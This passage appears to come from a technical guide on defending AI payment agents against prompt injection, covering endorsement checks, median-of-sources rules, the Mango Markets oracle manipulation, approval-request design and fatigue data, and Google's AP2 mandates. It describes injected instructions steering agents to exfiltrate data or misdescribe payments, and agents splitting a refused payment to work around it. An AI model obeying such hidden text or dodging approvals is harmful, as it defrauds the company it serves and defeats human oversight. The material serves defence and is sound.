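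A range check can limit the damage from a false number. Suppose a company owes $4,800 and accepts exchange rates only within 5% of a reference rate of $1.20 to the euro, or from $1.14 to $1.26. The check rejects a rate of $0.12, which would have raised the payment from €4,000 to €40,000. An attacker who controls the web page that supplies the rate can still show $1.14, but the company then overpays by about €211.

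The reference has to come from a source the attacker can't influence. If the software compares each day's rate with the last one it accepted, an attacker can lower the rate by 5% a day, and every step will pass. After ten days the rate is about $0.72, and the company pays €6,681 for the same invoice. A rate that the finance department sets each month avoids this drift, but a sharp market move will block legitimate payments until someone updates the rate.

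### Taking the payee from a trusted record

Often the agent doesn't need to rely on the outside value. If the company already holds a trusted copy of the supplier's payment details, the agent can use an invoice only to find the supplier's record and take the payee from there. If an attacker emails a perfect imitation of the supplier's invoice with a different account number, the payment still goes to the real supplier and not to the attacker, though the company may have to ask for its money back.

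The protection depends on how the account number got into the record. In our example it came from an outside directory, so looking it up shows only that the directory once contained it. The company can fix this by keeping proposed and confirmed account numbers in separate columns. The import job and the agent may write to the proposed column, but only the certified procedure may write to the confirmed column, which is the one payments use. A thief who breaks into the directory then can't redirect a payment, because the change reaches only the proposed column.

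Outside data can still influence which record the agent finds. If an invoice names the wrong supplier, the agent finds a correct account number for the wrong company. This allows far fewer possible payees than taking the account number from the invoice, because the payee must be someone the company already deals with. But a dishonest supplier could still bill for goods it never delivered. Accounts departments guard against this by comparing the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record. The company's own staff produce both documents, so the comparison can verify the amount as well as the payee.

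When the invoice and the order agree, the agent should send the bank the amount from the order. The figures are equal, but using the trusted copy prevents the software from checking one field and paying from another.

### Signatures, sender authentication and age

A digital signature lets a recipient check that someone with a particular secret key signed a message and that nobody has changed it since. In DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), a common version for email, the sender's mail server signs a message and the recipient's server verifies the signature with a public key from the sender's domain. This exposes a stranger who forges a supplier's address without access to the key, but not one who registers a similarly spelled domain and signs correctly for it, or one who has stolen the password to the supplier's mailbox.

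A valid signature shrinks W(*x*), the set of possible writers. Anyone able to email the company could have written an unsigned invoice, but only people who can use the supplier's signing key could have signed one. None of them has authority over the company's payments, so the signed invoice is still untrusted for a payment. The company may accept a supplier's signed statement on a particular matter, such as its postal address, but this takes a separate endorsement rule that someone in the company has to approve.

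A signature also remains valid after the signed information goes out of date. A thief who gains control of an old account could resend the supplier's genuine message from two years ago, and the signature would still verify. The signed text therefore needs a date or serial number, and the company's software must reject old messages and repeats.

An age limit on cached data keeps an agent from relying on old records, but a fresh copy will include any change an attacker has just made to the source. A safer design fetches a new copy before each payment, compares it with the confirmed value and holds the payment if they differ. The payment tool must then receive the exact value that passed the check. If it fetches the record again, someone could change the record between the check and the payment.

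### Second sources and the median

Checking a value against a second source helps if nobody can write to both. If an agent accepts an exchange rate only when two such sources agree on it, an attacker has to falsify both. Label propagation doesn't capture this benefit, because combining two untrusted rates gives another untrusted rate with a larger set of possible writers. The developer therefore has to write the agreement rule as an endorsement procedure.

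Exchange rates from different websites rarely match to the last digit, so the procedure needs a way to combine them. The median, the middle value in order of size, has a useful guarantee. Suppose there are 2*f* + 1 sources and at most *f* of them are corrupt. Then:

lowest honest value ≤ median ≤ highest honest value

The median always lies between the lowest and highest honest values, however extreme the false values are and whether or not the attackers cooperate. The median and the values below it number *f* + 1. At most *f* of them are corrupt, so at least one is honest, and the median can't be lower than the lowest honest value. Likewise, at least one of the *f* + 1 values from the median upwards is honest, so the median can't be higher than the highest honest value.

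With five websites, *f* is 2. The table shows what the company would pay for the $4,800 invoice if an attacker falsified the rates on some of those websites.

| Situation | Rates in order (dollars to the euro) | Median | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five rates are honest | 1.18, 1.19, 1.20, 1.21, 1.22 | 1.20 | €4,000 |
| An attacker falsifies two | 0.12, 0.12, 1.18, 1.19, 1.20 | 1.18 | €4,068 |
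| An attacker falsifies three | 0.12, 0.12, 0.12, 1.18, 1.19 | 0.12 | €40,000 |

If two of the five rates are false, the company overpays by €68 when it uses the median. If it used the average instead, the rate would be about $0.76 to the euro and the company would pay €6,299 in total. If three rates are false, the median no longer protects the company.

The number *f* has to be large enough to cover sources that can go wrong together. Suppose three of the five websites copy their rate from one data feed. A break-in or a programming mistake at the feed changes all three at once. The five rates might then be 0.12, 0.12, 0.12, 1.19 and 1.21, and the company pays €40,000 after a single break-in. Asking ten more websites that use the same feed would make the result look more reliable but would not prevent this.

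The company can fix this by finding out where each website gets its rate and counting each feed once. That leaves three rates, 0.12, 1.19 and 1.21, with a median of 1.19 and a payment of €4,034. The median now protects the company against one corrupt source, even the shared feed, which could make the median wrong on its own when it was counted three times. However, websites don't always disclose their suppliers and may change them without notice.

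Missing answers weaken the guarantee too. If two honest websites are offline and two of the remaining three are corrupt, the median of those three rates is false. The procedure should hold the payment unless enough websites reply. Otherwise, the attacker can take honest websites offline instead of breaking into a third one.

Account numbers have no meaningful middle value, so the check has to use the majority answer instead. If all the honest sources give the same number, it appears at least *f* + 1 times among 2*f* + 1 answers. But a company will struggle to find even three independent sources for a supplier's bank details. The invoice, the directory entry and the supplier's website may all come from one person in the supplier's office, or from an attacker with that person's password.

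### The Mango Markets loans

In October 2022 a trader obtained very large loans from Mango Markets, a crypto exchange that ran on self-executing programs, by changing the prices it relied on. The exchange let users borrow against the value of what they held there, and it took its prices from an oracle, a program that brings outside data onto a blockchain. The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), set out its allegations against the trader, Avraham Eisenberg, in its *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2023).

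According to the complaint, the oracle averaged the price of a token called MNGO on three other exchanges. MNGO had been trading at about $0.04. Eisenberg opened two anonymous accounts on Mango Markets with $5 million in each. One account bet that MNGO would rise and the other took the opposite side, so he was trading with himself. He then bought large quantities of MNGO on all three exchanges within half an hour. On one of them, where traders bought an average of about 120,000 tokens an hour, he bought more than a million for a little over $75,000.

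The price rose to $0.13, $0.45 and $0.91 on the three exchanges, and to $0.54 on Mango Markets. His winning position grew from about $19 million to more than $200 million on paper. He borrowed $114 million against it, almost everything the platform had available, and moved the money elsewhere. The price then fell to about $0.02, so the loans were no longer adequately secured. Two days later, holders of the token approved a settlement in which he returned about $67 million and kept $47 million.

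Using the median price would not have protected the platform. The median was $0.45, eleven times the starting price, because all three sources were wrong, and a median of three sources is guaranteed to be reliable only if no more than one is wrong. Signatures and age limits would also have failed, because the exchanges were reporting recent prices from real trades.

A check against the token's recent price history might have helped. MNGO had stayed close to $0.04 for the first ten days of October, so a rule that suspended lending after a sudden tenfold rise would have stopped these loans, though it would also have delayed honest borrowers after a real jump. The developers could also have compared the cost of moving the price with the amount that someone could then borrow. A token whose price can rise tenfold on an exchange after $75,000 of purchases is poor security for a loan of $114 million,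 however many exchanges report that price. The dollar-to-euro market is far too large for a thief to move for the sake of an invoice, so our agent's weak point is the website that displays the rate.

A federal jury in New York convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud, but Judge Arun Subramanian overturned the verdict in May 2025. He found that prosecutors had not shown that an essential part of either commodities offence took place in the court's district, according to the law firm Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025). He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the evidence didn't support the finding that Eisenberg had made false representations to Mango Markets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025). Prosecutors appealed the acquittal, arguing that the judge had "ignored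 critical evidence", according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*.

Another law firm's analysis, WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), describes open-market manipulation as working solely through trading, without allegedly fraudulent statements. Verification software has a similar difficulty with such manipulation, because a check for forged or altered data finds nothing when the attacker has changed the thing being measured.

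### Extraction into a fixed form

Most of these checks don't work on the free text of an email, because software can't compare a paragraph with a purchase order. A quarantined model can first copy the relevant details into fixed fields. FIDES enforces the format of these fields through constrained decoding, which prevents the model from producing output that doesn't fit a given pattern, such as a six-digit order number.

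Constrained decoding guarantees the form of the answer but not its accuracy, so the result remains untrusted until it passes a check. With extraction and the earlier methods together, the agent can finally pay the invoice. Suppose the company's own order system says that an employee ordered packaging for $4,800, and the warehouse has recorded the delivery:

1. The quarantined model extracts the order number, the amount and the invoice number from the email. All three are untrusted.
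2. A certified procedure looks for an unpaid order with that number and a recorded delivery. If it finds none, or if the order's amount differs from the invoice's, it rejects the invoice.
3. If everything matches, the procedure returns the supplier and the amount from the order, labelled trusted for this payment, and reserves the order so that a second invoice can't use it.
4. The payment software takes the supplier's account number from the confirmed column.
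5. Another procedure takes the median of five independent exchange rates, checks its range and endorses a rate of $1.20. The calculator divides $4,800 by it and returns €4,000, which is trusted because both inputs are.
6. The main model, which has not read the email, calls the payment tool with variables for the account, the amount and the memo.

The payment rule from the previous section now allows the call, since only the memo is untrusted. The email still determined which order the agent paid. An outsider who guessed the number of an unpaid order could make the company pay a real supplier the right sum for goods already received, perhaps a few weeks early. The company can reasonably accept that risk.

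### When one bit is the whole decision

When a question has no matching record, designers may be tempted to let the quarantined model answer yes or no. Costa and colleagues allow a policy to accept such an answer for a high-impact action even when it is untrusted, reasoning that its type limits the influence of untrusted data to one bit.

A value with *n* possible outcomes carries at most log₂ *n* bits. A ten-digit account number can therefore carry about 33 bits and a choice among 200 suppliers about 7.6. A yes or no can carry only one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction to the main model.

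Financial loss doesn't depend on the number of bits, however. The answer to "Should the company pay this invoice?" is a single bit, but it decides whether the money is sent. An attacker who controls the answer, through hidden text or an ordinary lie, can choose whichever outcome costs the company more. That bit is worth €4,000 to the attacker if the invoice is for €4,000, and €400,000 if it is for €400,000. A false answer to "Does the customer want a paper receipt?" is also one bit, but it hardly matters.

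Bits also add up over a run. An agent that asks the same question about 50 invoices gives outsiders 50 chances to trigger a payment. Any ten-digit account number can be specified with 34 yes-or-no answers, so a program that built a payee's account number from many small answers would defeat the purpose of the limit.

A yes-or-no answer is much safer if it can only hold a payment back. Let *A* be 1 if the payment has passed every trusted check and 0 otherwise, and let *b* be the untrusted answer, with 1 for yes. The company can use the rule:

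pay = *A* × *b*

If an attacker forces *b* to 1, the rule reduces to *A*, the same result as if the company had never asked the quarantined model. If the attacker forces *b* to 0, the payment waits. Asking the model "Is this invoice free of signs of tampering?" could therefore be a useful extra check, provided that a "yes" never replaces one of the trusted checks.

### Judgment integrity

Some tasks can't be reduced to matching fields. Suppose the company pays a building contractor in stages, and the agent has to decide from the contractor's progress report whether a stage is complete. At least one model has to read the report, because it is the evidence. But the contractor wrote it and may have filled it with praise for the work.

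Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, call the missing property judgment integrity. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the untrusted data that the agent has to read, and *J*(*q*, *d*) the agent's decision. An attacker adds some material δ to the data. The addition is task-irrelevant if it wouldn't change the answer of someone who reasoned correctly. Judgment integrity requires that, for every task-irrelevant addition:

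*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

Here *d* ⊕ δ is the data with the addition. In the paper's main example, an agent reviews a scientific paper that includes a claim that experts widely regard it as the best work in its field. The claim does not change the research, so it should not change the score. If the score changes, the agent has violated judgment integrity, even though it followed no injected instruction and made no unauthorized tool call.

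Labels can't guarantee this property because they record who could have written the data, and the contractor could have written the report with or without the extra praise. Both versions have the same label, so a rule based only on labels has to treat them alike, even if the agent would approve one and reject the other. Blocking every action based on the report is safe, but then the agent can never release a stage payment. If someone endorses the report, the praise becomes trusted along with the facts.

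Qu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about existing systems. They rate CaMeL as fully protecting against injected instructions and unauthorized data flows but not protecting judgment at all, because its guarantees cover tool calls and not the reasoning behind them. They rate two programs that detect injected instructions as partly protecting judgment, since removing an explicit instruction sometimes removes the manipulation too. Their position paper bases these assessments on argument, not new experiments. They answer the objection that judgment integrity is too vague to be useful by arguing that naming the gap is worthwhile even though current techniques address it poorly.

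False facts are a harder problem for the definition. If the contractor writes that the roof is finished when it isn't, a careful reader with only the report would approve the payment. If the lie counts as task-relevant because it changes what such a reader would conclude, judgment integrity doesn't cover it. If the right answer depends on the actual roof, the agent would have to detect the lie without seeing the building. Under either interpretation, better reasoning about the report can't replace a photograph from the company's own inspector.

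A developer can test for the simpler failures by adding irrelevant praise, urgency or claims of expert approval to a set of reports and counting how often the decision changes. Any change reveals a weakness, but a clean result covers only the additions the developer tried, not every possible addition, as the definition requires. Where the contract allows it, the company can replace the judgment with facts it can check, such as a signed inspection certificate or a count of delivered parts. In the remaining cases, the agent can summarize the report, but a person should decide whether to release the money.

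## Asking a person to confirm

A checkpoint should request a person's confirmation when the decision depends on something the person knows or can find out but the software can't. If an employee ordered packaging by telephone, the company's order system has no record to match against the invoice, but the employee remembers roughly what it should cost. This is why the payment rule requires a person to confirm an untrusted amount. If nobody answers the request, the payment should wait.

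### Approving an action and endorsing a datum

An employee who says yes to "Send €4,000 to this supplier?" approves an action, and the approval covers only that call with those arguments. If the employee instead confirms that a bank account belongs to the supplier, they endorse a piece of data. This changes the data's label, so the checkpoint can rely on it for later payments too.

If the supplier sends four invoices a month and an endorsement lasts a year, one confirmation of the account number covers 48 payments, although each amount still has to pass its own check. If the company relied on approvals alone, someone would have to confirm the same account number 48 times, and would probably stop checking it after the first few.

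Mistaken endorsements also last longer. Wrongly approving one €4,000 payment loses only that amount, but a wrong endorsement could lose up to €192,000 over the year if every invoice were for €4,000 and nobody noticed. An endorsement therefore deserves a more thorough check than a single payment.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an email with a to-do list of ten items, each of which requires a high-impact call. If the agent reads the email without the user's endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten calls. If the user endorses the email first, the agent can make the calls without asking again. However, endorsing the whole email also endorses any hidden text in it, so the user would have to see everything the model will see. For the invoice agent, endorsing only the account number is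 safer.

### PRUDENTIA

In FIDES, the model doesn't know the policy that the surrounding software enforces, so it may open a variable unnecessarily and cause the software to block a later payment. Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES to avoid such mistakes. They made three changes:

- The tool descriptions include the policy for each tool, and the model keeps track of the label of its own context.
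- Before opening a variable, the model is supposed to call a planning tool, where it explains why it needs the contents and lists the calls it expects to make afterwards.
- When it opens a variable, the model can either ask the user to endorse the contents, which keeps the context trusted, or open it without asking.

An agent does better to open a variable without asking when it has no high-impact calls left to make. In one test run, a user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a password-reset link from an email. The agent read both without requesting an endorsement because it only had to show the results to the user. FIDES still checks every call, so poor planning leads to extra requests or unfinished tasks, not to unapproved payments.

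Kolluri and colleagues also propose two measures of autonomy. Let *v*(*τ*) be the number of times a person has to intervene in run *τ*. The human-in-the-loop load, or HITL load, adds up these interventions over all the runs that complete their task:

HITL load = Σ *v*(*τ*), over completed runs

The other measure, TCR@*k*, is the share of all tasks the agent completes with at most *k* interventions per task. TCR@0 counts only the tasks it completes alone. The researchers argue that earlier tests compared guarded agents working alone with unguarded agents that would, in practice, have needed a person to approve their high-impact calls.

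Four agents each ran the AgentDojo benchmark five times. The basic agent asks for approval of every high-impact call. The second adds a label for the whole context and asks only when a call breaks the policy. The other two, FIDES and PRUDENTIA, also ask only then, but they can keep untrusted data in variables.

| Model | Load: basic agent | Load: basic agent with labels | Load: FIDES | Load: PRUDENTIA | TCR@0: FIDES | TCR@0: PRUDENTIA |
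|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4 | 39.4 | 7.8 | 23.8 | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 48.2 | 32.4 | 18.8 | 16.4 | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 48.6 | 34.6 | 36.8 | 19.2 | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 52.0 | 40.4 | 41.3 | 7.3 | 57.1% | 72.7% |

The paper's headline reduction of up to 1.9 times is relative to FIDES, with o4-mini as the model. PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks in that comparison (73.2% against 75.7% with unlimited help), though the difference is within the variation between runs. The paper also reports a reduction of up to 2.9 times relative to the basic agent with o3-mini.

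Both figures leave out the results for GPT-5 and GPT-4o. With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA needed 5.7 times fewer interventions than FIDES and completed about as many tasks. With GPT-4o, it needed three times as many interventions as FIDES. This is partly because it completed more tasks, but it also completed fewer without any intervention. Giving the model the policy seems to help only if the model can plan well enough to use it.

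The second benchmark, WASP, uses simulated copies of Reddit and the coding site GitLab, with hostile instructions in posts and issue reports. These instructions diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the site and the model. None diverted PRUDENTIA, which also needed no human help. But the users' tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so PRUDENTIA never had to read the untrusted text. Paying the invoices due this week is harder because that task is data-dependent.

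No people took part in either test. Kolluri and colleagues counted the requests and assumed that a person would approve the harmless calls and stop the malicious ones. They leave the design of the requests to future work.

### What the request should show

Many current confirmation requests show a command but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. A request to confirm a payment has the same fault if it shows an account number but not where the number came from.

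Suppose the employee ordered the packaging by telephone, and the supplier has changed banks since the last payment. A more useful request could look like this:

```
Your instruction     "pay the invoices due this week"
Payment              €4,000 to the packaging supplier, account ending 4417
Amount               $4,800, from an emailed invoice; no matching order
Exchange rate        $1.20 to the euro, median of five sources
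Account              confirmed by finance, by telephone, on 2 October
Since last payment   NEW ACCOUNT; the last invoice was for $1,600
If this is wrong     the transfer can't be undone; only the payee can refund it

[Approve]    [Correct the amount]    [Reject]
```

The employee can see from the origins that the amount is the value to question. The comparison with the last payment draws attention to a new account or an unusual sum, which the employee might miss in a list of familiar details. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that prompts show whether an action is recoverable, and the warning about refunds does this.

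Like the button for correcting the amount, Amazon's Bedrock Agents already lets a person change a call's parameters as well as confirm the call, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The system can trust an amount that the employee types, since the employee has authority over it, but typing it serves as a check only if the employee doesn't copy it from the invoice.

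An approval should apply only to the values shown on the screen, so the checkpoint must request a new approval if any of them changes. For a similar reason, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has users sign what they approve. A rejection should cover more than the rejected call. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for a workaround after a refusal, so an agent that is refused a €4,000 payment might try two payments of €2,000. The orchestrator can prevent this by blocking all further payments for the rejected invoice.

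Ordinary software should fill in the request from the call's actual arguments and their labels. A model that has read the email should not write the request, because hidden text that can make the model propose a payment can also make it describe the payment as "routine, details already verified". The *Singapore Consensus* mentions work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks of this kind, in which a harmless-looking summary exploits people's tendency to trust automated systems. If the request includes any text from the email, such as the memo, the software should mark it as an outsider's, because an attacker could write "approved by finance" in the memo.

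*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the design of a confirmation request matters. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some supplier invoices. An injected instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains the raw rows.

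The proposed screen shows the user's original restriction word for word, along with a statement that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and a link to the recorded steps behind that statement. The information comes from software that logs the agent's calls and tracks which files came from which, never from the agent's own description of what it did.

Eighty volunteers each used one of four screens to judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions.

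| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Original restriction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, linked into a stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The benefit of linking those facts is less certain. After adjustment, the unsafe approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower on the screen that linked them than on the one that didn't, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, both screens had 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

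Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. The screen also depends on the software behind it, which missed seven of 120 violations in a separate test and was inconclusive on another six.

### Approval fatigue

People who answer many requests tend to stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. The largest measurement with an AI agent comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had 1,053 paid testers use its coding agent in a test environment. In each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

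Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was replacing most of these prompts with an automated classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may also have been less careful than usual, since none of their own code was at risk. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the drop during a session, because the stakes were the same at the start.

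Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did much better, rejecting 45% of unsafe requests even with the shortest description. But reviewing requests was their only task, and half the requests were unsafe. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants in the human-in-the-loop group approved 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond the agent's task (40.3%). A company's approvers will see bad payments far less often than participants in either experiment did, so Anthropic's figures may be a better guide to the risk.

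Some users turn off confirmation requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. Human review was a factor in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the agent had acted on automatic approval.

People seem to pay more attention to broader questions. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of individual permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Attention may not explain the whole difference, since most commands are safe and people may reject a plan because they dislike the approach. Still, the difference gives some support for asking fewer, broader questions, as endorsement does.

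### How many requests reach a person

If a company's agents propose *N* high-impact calls a day and the checkpoint sends a share *b* of them to a person, that person receives *N* × *b* requests. The table assumes 400 calls a day and 33.2 seconds per decision, the median for the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study. The 78% rate is for the basic agent with labels, and the 14% rate is for PRUDENTIA. Each is the system's load with GPT-5 divided by the load of the basic agent without labels, which asks about every call. Both rates come from AgentDojo's tasks, so a company's own rates could be very different.

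| Share sent to a person | Requests a day | Time a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (every call) | 400 | 3 h 41 min |
| 78% (label for the whole context) | 312 | 2 h 53 min |
| 14% (PRUDENTIA) | 56 | 31 min |
| 2% | 8 | 4 min |

One employee could find time to review 312 requests, but 262 of them would come after the first 50. By that point, Anthropic's testers were catching only about one dangerous command in twenty. At 14%, only six requests would come after the first 50. A stricter checkpoint can therefore make a company less safe if it sends everything it blocks to the same person. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes this argument using models of a reviewer who tires, and recommends treating human attention as a limited resource.

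Verifying more data automatically, or endorsing data that many payments share, is a better way to reduce confirmation requests than raising the threshold for asking. A higher threshold lets more unchecked payments through.

### Approvers who see only the false data

A well-rested approver can still be deceived if all the evidence comes from the attacker. In business email compromise, a fraudster takes over or imitates a supplier's or manager's email account and asks an employee to make a payment or change an account number. The employee often follows company procedure and approves the payment. The invoice, the explanation and the new account number all agree because the fraudster wrote them.

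The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 24,768 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center about business email compromise, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. Only investment fraud cost victims more. In 2024 there were 21,442 complaints and losses of close to $2.8 billion, according to Nacha's *FBI's IC3 Finds Almost $8.5 Billion Lost to Business Email Compromise* (2025). These figures show that human approval often fails to stop a payment to a false account, though they cover only what victims reported and don't indicate how many cases involved AI agents.

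The usual defence is a call-back, in which an employee phones the supplier before the company accepts a new account number. The employee uses a phone number the company had before the request arrived, because one given in the email may belong to the thief. A reply to the email may also reach the thief. An incoming call doesn't confirm the request, since anyone can claim to be the supplier. The employee should ask the supplier to read out the account number, because a busy person may say yes to a number read to them without checking it.

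The stored telephone number needs the same protection as the account number. Even then, a call-back won't catch a thief who works for the supplier and answers its telephone. A call-back might take ten minutes, which is too long for each of 400 payments but reasonable for each new or changed account, because one confirmation covers later payments to that account.

Two-person approval requires a second employee to agree before a payment is sent. If each approver misses 24% of bad requests and their mistakes are independent, both will miss about 6% of them. But if both see the same forged invoice on the same screen, they will tend to make the same mistake, and each may assume the other has checked it properly. They should therefore check different evidence. One can make the call-back while the other compares the invoice with the order and the delivery.

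At least one of the two approvers should be someone other than the employee who gave the agent the task. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that a user has to pursue a goal and oversee the agent at the same time, and an employee who wants the invoices paid by Friday has a reason to click "approve". The agent can't be an approver either, so it must have no access to any employee's login for the approval system.

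## Payments: what signed mandates and spending limits cover

When an employee approves an agent's payment, the company's system records the approval, but the shop and the card network see only the agent's request. They can check a mandate, which is a signed statement of what a user has authorized an agent to buy or pay. A mandate can also replace many confirmations with one, because the user can approve a set of limits in advance.

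Google announced an open scheme for such mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. The first version covered card payments by users who were present to approve them. In April 2026 Google released version 0.2, which lets an agent pay while its user is away, and transferred the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* still described version 0.2 in late August.

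### Roles and mandates

AP2 divides the work of a purchase among five roles:

- The *shopping agent* finds products, assembles the order and carries out the purchase.
- The *merchant* sells the goods and signs the contents and price of the order.
- The *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details and releases a token that can pay for one purchase.
- The *merchant payment processor* checks the token and processes the payment.
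- The *trusted surface* is the screen on which the user reads and approves a mandate.

One company can play several of these roles. Any role except the trusted surface may use a language model to handle communication, but all the checks have to run in ordinary software.

A *checkout mandate* shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a *payment mandate* shows the credential provider and the processor what the agent may pay. Either kind can be closed, which means it covers one finished order, or open, which means it sets limits for an order that doesn't exist yet.

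If the user is present, the agent assembles an order, the merchant signs it, and the user approves closed mandates for that exact order. If the user will be away, they approve open mandates beforehand that contain limits. The agent later signs the closed mandates with its own key, and the merchant and the credential provider check them against those limits.

### One purchase and its signatures

The documentation includes sample data for a purchase made while the user is absent. The user wants one pair of limited-edition shoes from a particular shop for no more than $200.

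1. The agent drafts two open mandates, and the trusted surface shows them to the user, who approves them. They name the shoes, the shop and the $200 limit. They also contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them, and they expire after an hour.
2. The agent puts the shoes in a cart, and the merchant signs an order for $199.
3. The agent signs a closed payment mandate for $199 from a card ending in 4242, and a closed checkout mandate for the order.
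4. The credential provider checks the closed payment mandate against the open one and releases a payment token.
5. The merchant checks the checkout mandates in the same way and sends the token to the processor, which confirms that it belongs to this order and takes the payment.
6. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

Both closed mandates contain a hash of the merchant's signed order. The hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the order, so a thief who stole the payment mandate for the shoes couldn't use it to buy a television.

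| Signature | What it binds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| On the open mandates, after the user's approval | The product, the quantity, the shop, the $200 limit, the expiry time and the agent's key | Whether the agent understood what the user wanted |
| The merchant's, on the order | The shoes, the $199 price, and the delivery and return terms | Whether the product description is true |
| The agent's, on the closed mandates | This order, payee, amount and card, and the open mandates they fall under | Why the agent chose this order |
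| The merchant's and the processor's, on the receipts | The result of the purchase and the closed mandates it relates to | Whether the shoes arrived |

Under AP2, the first signature can come from the user's own key. The company that provides the agent can instead sign after the user has approved, as in this example. That company has to keep its key where the agent can't use it, or the agent could sign its own permission.

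### Limits instead of prevention

AP2's designers assume that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible", and they tell developers to treat every language model and agent as a potential attacker. The protocol relies on the user's limits to contain the damage a deceived agent can do. This works because the merchant and the credential provider check the limits in their own software, where hostile text in the agent's context has no effect.

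Such limits are much stronger than ones the agent can change, like the spending caps in the Cornell Tech and Yale test. An AP2 agent could ignore a €500 limit and sign a mandate for €900, but the credential provider would reject it. A verifier must also reject any mandate that contains a type of limit it doesn't recognize.

A payment mandate can limit the amount of each payment, the total amount, and the number and frequency of payments. It can also restrict the payees, the cards or accounts, and the dates. A checkout mandate can list the acceptable merchants and products.

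However, the shopping agent drafts the mandate that contains these limits. If the agent has already read a hostile web page, it could propose a limit of €5,000 instead of €500, or add a thief to the list of payees. The trusted surface would display the change accurately, but the user would have to notice it. It is safer to draft the mandate before the agent reads any outside text, or to have ordinary software fill it in from a form.

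### Calculating the largest loss

Suppose our company also lets its agent order packaging online without supervision. The finance manager approves an open payment mandate that allows:

- no more than €500 per purchase (*m*);
- one purchase a month, up to 12 in all (*n*);
- a total budget of €4,500 (*B*);
- payments to three named suppliers only.

The largest possible loss, *L*, is the smaller of the budget and the cost of making every purchase at the maximum price:

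*L* = min(*n* × *m*, *B*) = min(12 × €500, €4,500) = €4,500

This assumes that everything the agent buys is worthless, so the real loss is smaller if the goods have some value. The table shows how the result changes when the manager leaves out some of the limits.

| Limits in the mandate | Largest loss | Possible recipients |
|---|---|---|
| All four | €4,500 | The three suppliers |
| No total budget | €6,000 | The three suppliers |
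| No limit per purchase | €4,500, possibly in one purchase | The three suppliers |
| No list of payees | €4,500 | Any merchant that can take the payment |
| Only the limit per purchase and the list of payees, with purchases allowed on demand | No fixed maximum until the mandate expires | The three suppliers |

The list of payees greatly reduces the risk without changing the amount. To collect the money, an attacker has to be one of the three suppliers or control one of their accounts, whereas without the list they could open a shop and collect it there.

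The monthly frequency also gives the company time to notice a problem. If an employee checks the card statement every month and cancels the mandate after the first bad purchase, the loss is at most €500. AP2 recommends that shopping agents notify users of purchases and let them manage active mandates. Each mandate has its own maximum, so if the finance manager approves a second one like this, the company could lose €9,000.

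The budget works only if someone keeps an accurate running total. Suppose the mandate allows two cards from different credential providers that don't share their records. Each provider might count only its own payments and allow €4,500, for a combined loss of €9,000. Restricting the mandate to one card avoids this.

A deceived agent might also sign several closed mandates at once, before anyone adds up the payments. AP2 forbids this, but the rule applies to the shopping agent, and credential providers may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to. The company should therefore keep the agent's signing key in ordinary software that checks each closed mandate before signing it, as the documentation suggests.

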